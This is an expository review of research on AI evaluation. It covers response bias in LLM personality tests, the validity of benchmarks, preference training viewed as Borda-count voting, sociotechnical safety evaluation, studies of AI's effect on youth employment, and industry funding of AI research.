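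A good questionnaire includes opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Someone who agrees strongly with one should disagree with the other. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed with both. They gave a 50-item questionnaire to three models and compared the answers with those of about a million people. Answers were scored from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the scores of the opposite statements, so a 5 became a 1, and subtracted the average of these reversed scores from the average score of the other statements. A consistent person scores about zero, and a program that always answers "strongly agree" scores 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is higher than the scores of 89% of people but not statistically significant.

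In a second experiment, the models answered a personality questionnaire as various characters, such as someone who loves to hike. People's answers to such questionnaires fall into five groups, and the answers within each group rise and fall together, which is the evidence for five separate personality traits. The models' answers didn't show this pattern, so a model's "extraversion" score can't mean what a person's does.

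All three models are now old. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, repeated the check on 56 models with a 300-item questionnaire and nearly 21,000 people for comparison. They treat each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise,

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, and b is a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the statement. The number k is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for opposite ones. A respondent's average is then about θ + b on the ordinary statements and 2m − θ + b on the opposite ones. If trait and bias vary independently, the covariance of these two averages across respondents is

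variance of b − variance of θ.

The correlation between the averages is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive when they differ mainly in the bias. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the differences between models to response bias, compared with 9–16% of those between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements. The ten proprietary models, the most capable in the study, were less biased but still did not match people overall.

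This matters to developers because some researchers use such tests to judge whether a model is inclined to take risks. Meyer and colleagues also show that whoever chooses the items can change the profile a model appears to have. The psychologists' technique of asking the opposite question has worked very well on language models, although the questionnaires themselves have so far worked poorly.

### What benchmarks measure

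Benchmarks meant to measure "reasoning" or "harmlessness" need the same scrutiny. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Of these, 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% came with some argument for or evidence of their validity, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

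Reusing questions because they are convenient can mislead researchers. An exam that students sit without calculators, for example, will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's good score is little evidence that it can handle harder numbers. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including first defining the quality being measured, testing separately for skills that the benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure, and studying models' errors.

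The review counts what researchers reported, but a benchmark can be valid even if nobody wrote down why. When two reviewers read the same paper, their judgements were only moderately consistent. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, and these may be better or worse than the ones it covers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the model rankings from the 48 that gave usable results. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order, and a benchmark that measures something else should agree with them less.

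Safety benchmarks often failed this test. Those with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", frequently agreed only weakly or not at all. A benchmark's scoring method predicted which others it would agree with about twice as well as its subject did. In one question from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so some apparent progress on bias may be progress in reasoning.

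Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because bias may consist of several largely unrelated things, and good tests of each would then disagree. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a general ability common to all tasks could explain some of the overlap between subjects. For BBQ, though, the content of the questions supports the same explanation as the statistics. The findings also held up when the researchers analysed older and newer models separately.

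### Preference training as an election

Social choice theory is the branch of economics that studies how individual preferences are combined into one collective decision. It applies to language models because developers train them on other people's preferences. Raters see two answers and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, that gives every answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption is that raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability

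e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score. This treats all raters as noisy judges of a single scale. In reality they differ, and the reward model usually has no information about who made each choice.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores put answers in the order of their Borda count. In an election under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. For n possible answers, the count is

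BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b),

where the sum runs over all answers b and p(a, b) is the share of choices in which a beats b. The reason is fairly simple. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted total of wins match its actual total, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher score, however little the people who chose it cared.

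Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of benefit and 40% prefer answer B by 10. Training favours A because it wins 60% of the comparisons. But if raters get no benefit from the answer they like less, the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4.0 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer American students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but may deprive others of their chance to go to college.

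Borda's rule doesn't always follow the majority either. Suppose the 60% rank a third answer, C, last, while the 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A still beats B in a direct comparison, but B now has the higher count, because everyone prefers B to C and only 60% prefer A to C. A developer could therefore change the winner by adding a weak answer to the comparisons. The 60% could make A win again by pretending to prefer C to B. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

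Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no way of fitting the scores can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice matters. Average benefit may not be the right goal either. It requires a common scale for different people's benefits, which many economists doubt exists, and it gives great weight to anyone with extreme preferences. Fitted scores do sometimes rank answers by average benefit, for example when raters' differences amount to similar random noise on every answer. Kirk and colleagues had criticised developers for treating disagreement between raters as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this disagreement still affects the result, through a voting rule that the developer may not know about.

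As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons missing from the data. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. It detected the mixture, although the reward model was not told which criterion each rater had used. When tested on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. One version of the new method did so in 32%, but in only 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their range, much as the finance paper ranks models by their worst answers. This version judged helpfulness almost as well as the ordinary model, with 66% of choices correct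 against 68%.

These figures are for reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them. The hidden context in the test was also a difference in instructions, which is simpler than a difference in what people need. To protect the students who need grants, a developer would probably have to record information about the raters or ask them how much each choice matters to them.

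## What surveys and observational data show

Tests of a reward model show how it ranks answers, but researchers would have to track students to learn whether those who follow a chatbot's advice miss out on grants. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that researchers do too little work of this second kind, based on their count of existing evaluations.

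### Three layers of safety evaluation

One framework sorts safety evaluations into three layers by what they examine. A capability evaluation covers the AI system itself, including its training data and answers. A human interaction evaluation covers the people who use the system, and a systemic impact evaluation covers the society, economy or natural environment around them.

To test a model's capacity for misinformation, an evaluator can count its false statements. Whether a false statement misleads anyone depends on who reads it, in what setting, and whether the product labels the text as machine-made, so the evaluator also needs an experiment with readers. Even if many readers believe the statement, public trust in the news may hold up in a country with fact-checkers and other institutions that people regard as authoritative. Measuring the effect on public trust would take evidence about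 the whole country, such as surveys of trust over several years.

Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and some methods apply to more than one layer. When testers try to make a model produce something harmful, its answers are evidence about its capabilities, and the effort the testers needed is evidence about how easily a malicious user could do the same.

The idea comes from system safety, the branch of engineering behind STPA. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to move from studying components to studying whole systems, as safety engineers did. They borrow less from the field than Rismani's group does, because STPA gives an analyst a procedure, while the three layers are mainly a reminder of where to look. The layers are easy to adopt for that reason, but it is also hard to show that they are wrong.

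For one survey, the co-authors and reviewers collected every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023 that had been used on a generative AI system, which produces text, images, audio or video. About 75% tested text. Four tested audio and none tested video, although an earlier experiment had found that people believe false information more readily on video than in writing. Few evaluations went beyond a system's capabilities to study its effects on users or society. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyped or abusive output, 60 covered only text. Several bias tests covered only skin colour or gender, which they treated as two categories, and ignored age, religion and social class.

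These figures are three years old and were rough at the time. The authors, who all worked at Google DeepMind, don't assume their list was complete. The list may well understate the work of economists and sociologists, who publish elsewhere and might not call a study of jobs or schools a safety evaluation.

The vocabulary has since spread to *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), which uses the three layers to describe how research on language technology has moved from testing components towards studying effects on society. The spread of the vocabulary is weak evidence that testing itself has changed. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so even capability tests still did not closely resemble ordinary use.

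### Jobs for young workers

Employment records are a good example of evidence about systemic impact because governments and payroll companies already keep them in detail. Three recent studies, from the United States, France and Canada, used such records to examine whether AI is reducing employment among young people, and came to different conclusions.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could automate each job's tasks, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed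 fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would have reached 1.10 times its old level, but it was only 0.89 times. The shortfall is therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people and had not dismissed more of them.

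The comparison with older workers makes some other explanations less likely, since a slump in banking, for example, should also affect 45-year-old bankers. It doesn't rule out a general slowdown in hiring, which hurts first-time job seekers the most. A further clue comes from Anthropic's published data on how people use its model Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly ask Claude to do tasks, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly ask for help.

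Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates. American rates started rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths only fell from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

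Education is harder to account for. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap, to about 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the pandemic disrupting their studies. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right, partly because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

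Young people's employment in exposed jobs had also changed unusually before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, it rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. AI is one possible explanation for the remaining 17.

The most worrying result for the study is that the employment gap for young workers nearly disappears in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public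 administration.

Government employment records fit the payroll data better. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the most exposed combinations of industry and state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring fell immediately, which is hard to explain by AI use because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that had just come out, although some may have stopped hiring in anticipation.

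Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) studied permanent contracts in France in *Generative AI*, a post for the central bank. Since November 2022, new permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap is smaller for older workers.

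That gap of about 21 points isn't directly comparable to the American 19%, because the French figure measures hires and the American one measures how many people have jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and each year it hires 20 and loses 20. If it now hires 14 and loses 14, its hiring has fallen by 30% but it still has 100 young employees. Something like this may have happened in France, where contract terminations fell too.

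Bergeaud and colleagues also compared total employment at firms that report intensive AI use with that at other firms, and found no significant difference. Comparing firms by reported use is more direct than ranking occupations by what AI could do in them. However, firms choose whether to use AI, and if growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide jobs that AI has replaced. A total for all ages can also hide a large change among the youngest workers, who make up less than 10% of the American sample.

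Another possible reason for the difference is that French firms use AI less. They report significantly lower AI adoption than other firms in the euro area, according to Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026). In a survey in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains. Economists could test whether AI causes the gap in hiring by checking whether the gap is wider in neighbouring countries where similar firms use AI more.

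Statistics Canada was more sceptical, and in November 2026 it found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Canada has had other shocks that could affect every kind of job. An earlier Statistics Canada article, *Tendances de l’emploi au Canada à l’ère de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists the pandemic, population growth through immigration, and trade tensions with the United States.

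Other shocks don't rule out a role for AI. The important question is whether hiring fell further in exposed jobs than in others, as it did in France. In *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA*, the Bank of Canada sees little sign of a large effect but some hints that people find it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations.

None of these studies establishes how many jobs young people have lost because of AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to. Their evidence that AI played some role is stronger than the French or Canadian evidence because it links the losses to a particular way of using AI as well as to exposure. AI could account for anywhere from a small part of the gap to most of it. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) also describes the net effect on employment as uncertain,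 because adoption is still modest and too little time has passed.

Such figures reflect all generative AI combined, so a developer can't use them to learn what its own model has done. The finding about how people use Claude is more helpful. If other developers published similar data, economists could check whether the pattern holds for other products, and a developer could see whether a new feature makes users more likely to hand over whole tasks.

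### Who pays for research on AI

Economists could study how people use Claude only because Anthropic chose to publish the data, and Anthropic could stop publishing it. Researchers who depend on a company for data or money may have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or professional reason to favour one result. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined how common such conflicts are in academic computer science. It makes the comparison with the tobacco industry that SoLaR's organisers gave as an example.

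In 1954, after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to treat people's health as their first responsibility and to cooperate with those who protected it. They also founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 it had spent over $130 million, and its grants had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Some of the research was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided which projects to fund, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The companies' motive became public only in 1998, through litigation.

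Abdalla and Abdalla found four aims in the tobacco record:

- The companies wanted to look socially responsible. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.
- They wanted influence over universities. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.
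- They wanted to steer what scientists studied. For example, they paid for research on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer.
- They wanted to find sympathetic academics. In what became known as the Whitecoat Project, Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists with no ties to the industry who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

They then looked for similar behaviour by technology companies. In leaked documents, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

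For their main evidence, the researchers checked whether each tenure-track research professor in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many professors' websites did not contain enough information to tell. The last column of this table shows the lowest and highest possible shares of professors with such funding, assuming that none or all of the unknown cases had it.

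| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

Abdalla and Abdalla stress that the share is higher among professors who have published on AI ethics than among computer scientists in general. But it is the same as among all professors working on AI. The simplest explanation is that companies fund AI research because they need it, and people who write about AI ethics are often AI researchers. The conflict of interest remains, but these figures don't support the idea that companies single out potential critics.

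Under a broader definition, which adds funding during graduate study and any past job or internship at one of the companies, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had a tie. That figure probably overstates how common ties are, because one internship on a CV establishes a tie, while ruling one out requires complete information about a career. Professors without ties are therefore more likely to be excluded as unknown. Including those with unknown histories, 32 of 49 (65%) had a known tie.

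The data also count a small award from ten years ago the same as a large current grant. They cover only four elite universities, which may attract more company money than others, and they end in 2020, before ChatGPT. Above all, Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. They cite evidence from other fields that industry money biases research, which makes an effect in AI plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

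Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that nobody can show that technology companies fund universities in order to influence them, because these companies have not had to hand over internal files as the tobacco companies did. They argue instead that the money distorts research whatever the intention. They also acknowledge that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that the damage from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues who read early versions could not see how funding might sway them. The comparison may persuade readers, but their disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google.

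A better test would compare professors who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. It would probably need to look at which questions they studied afterwards as well as their answers, since the Council for Tobacco Research did much of its damage by funding respectable work on other subjects.

Abdalla and Abdalla think cutting financial ties is a better remedy than disclosing them. AI researchers would lose more by this than health researchers did, because health researchers can study smokers without a cigarette company's permission. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work on a commercial AI system is nearly impossible without access that the company controls, so they want laws requiring companies to give access to academics who take no money from them. Where a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can already test the model without asking, but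 they still can't see how people use it, which they would need to know to study its effects on people and jobs.
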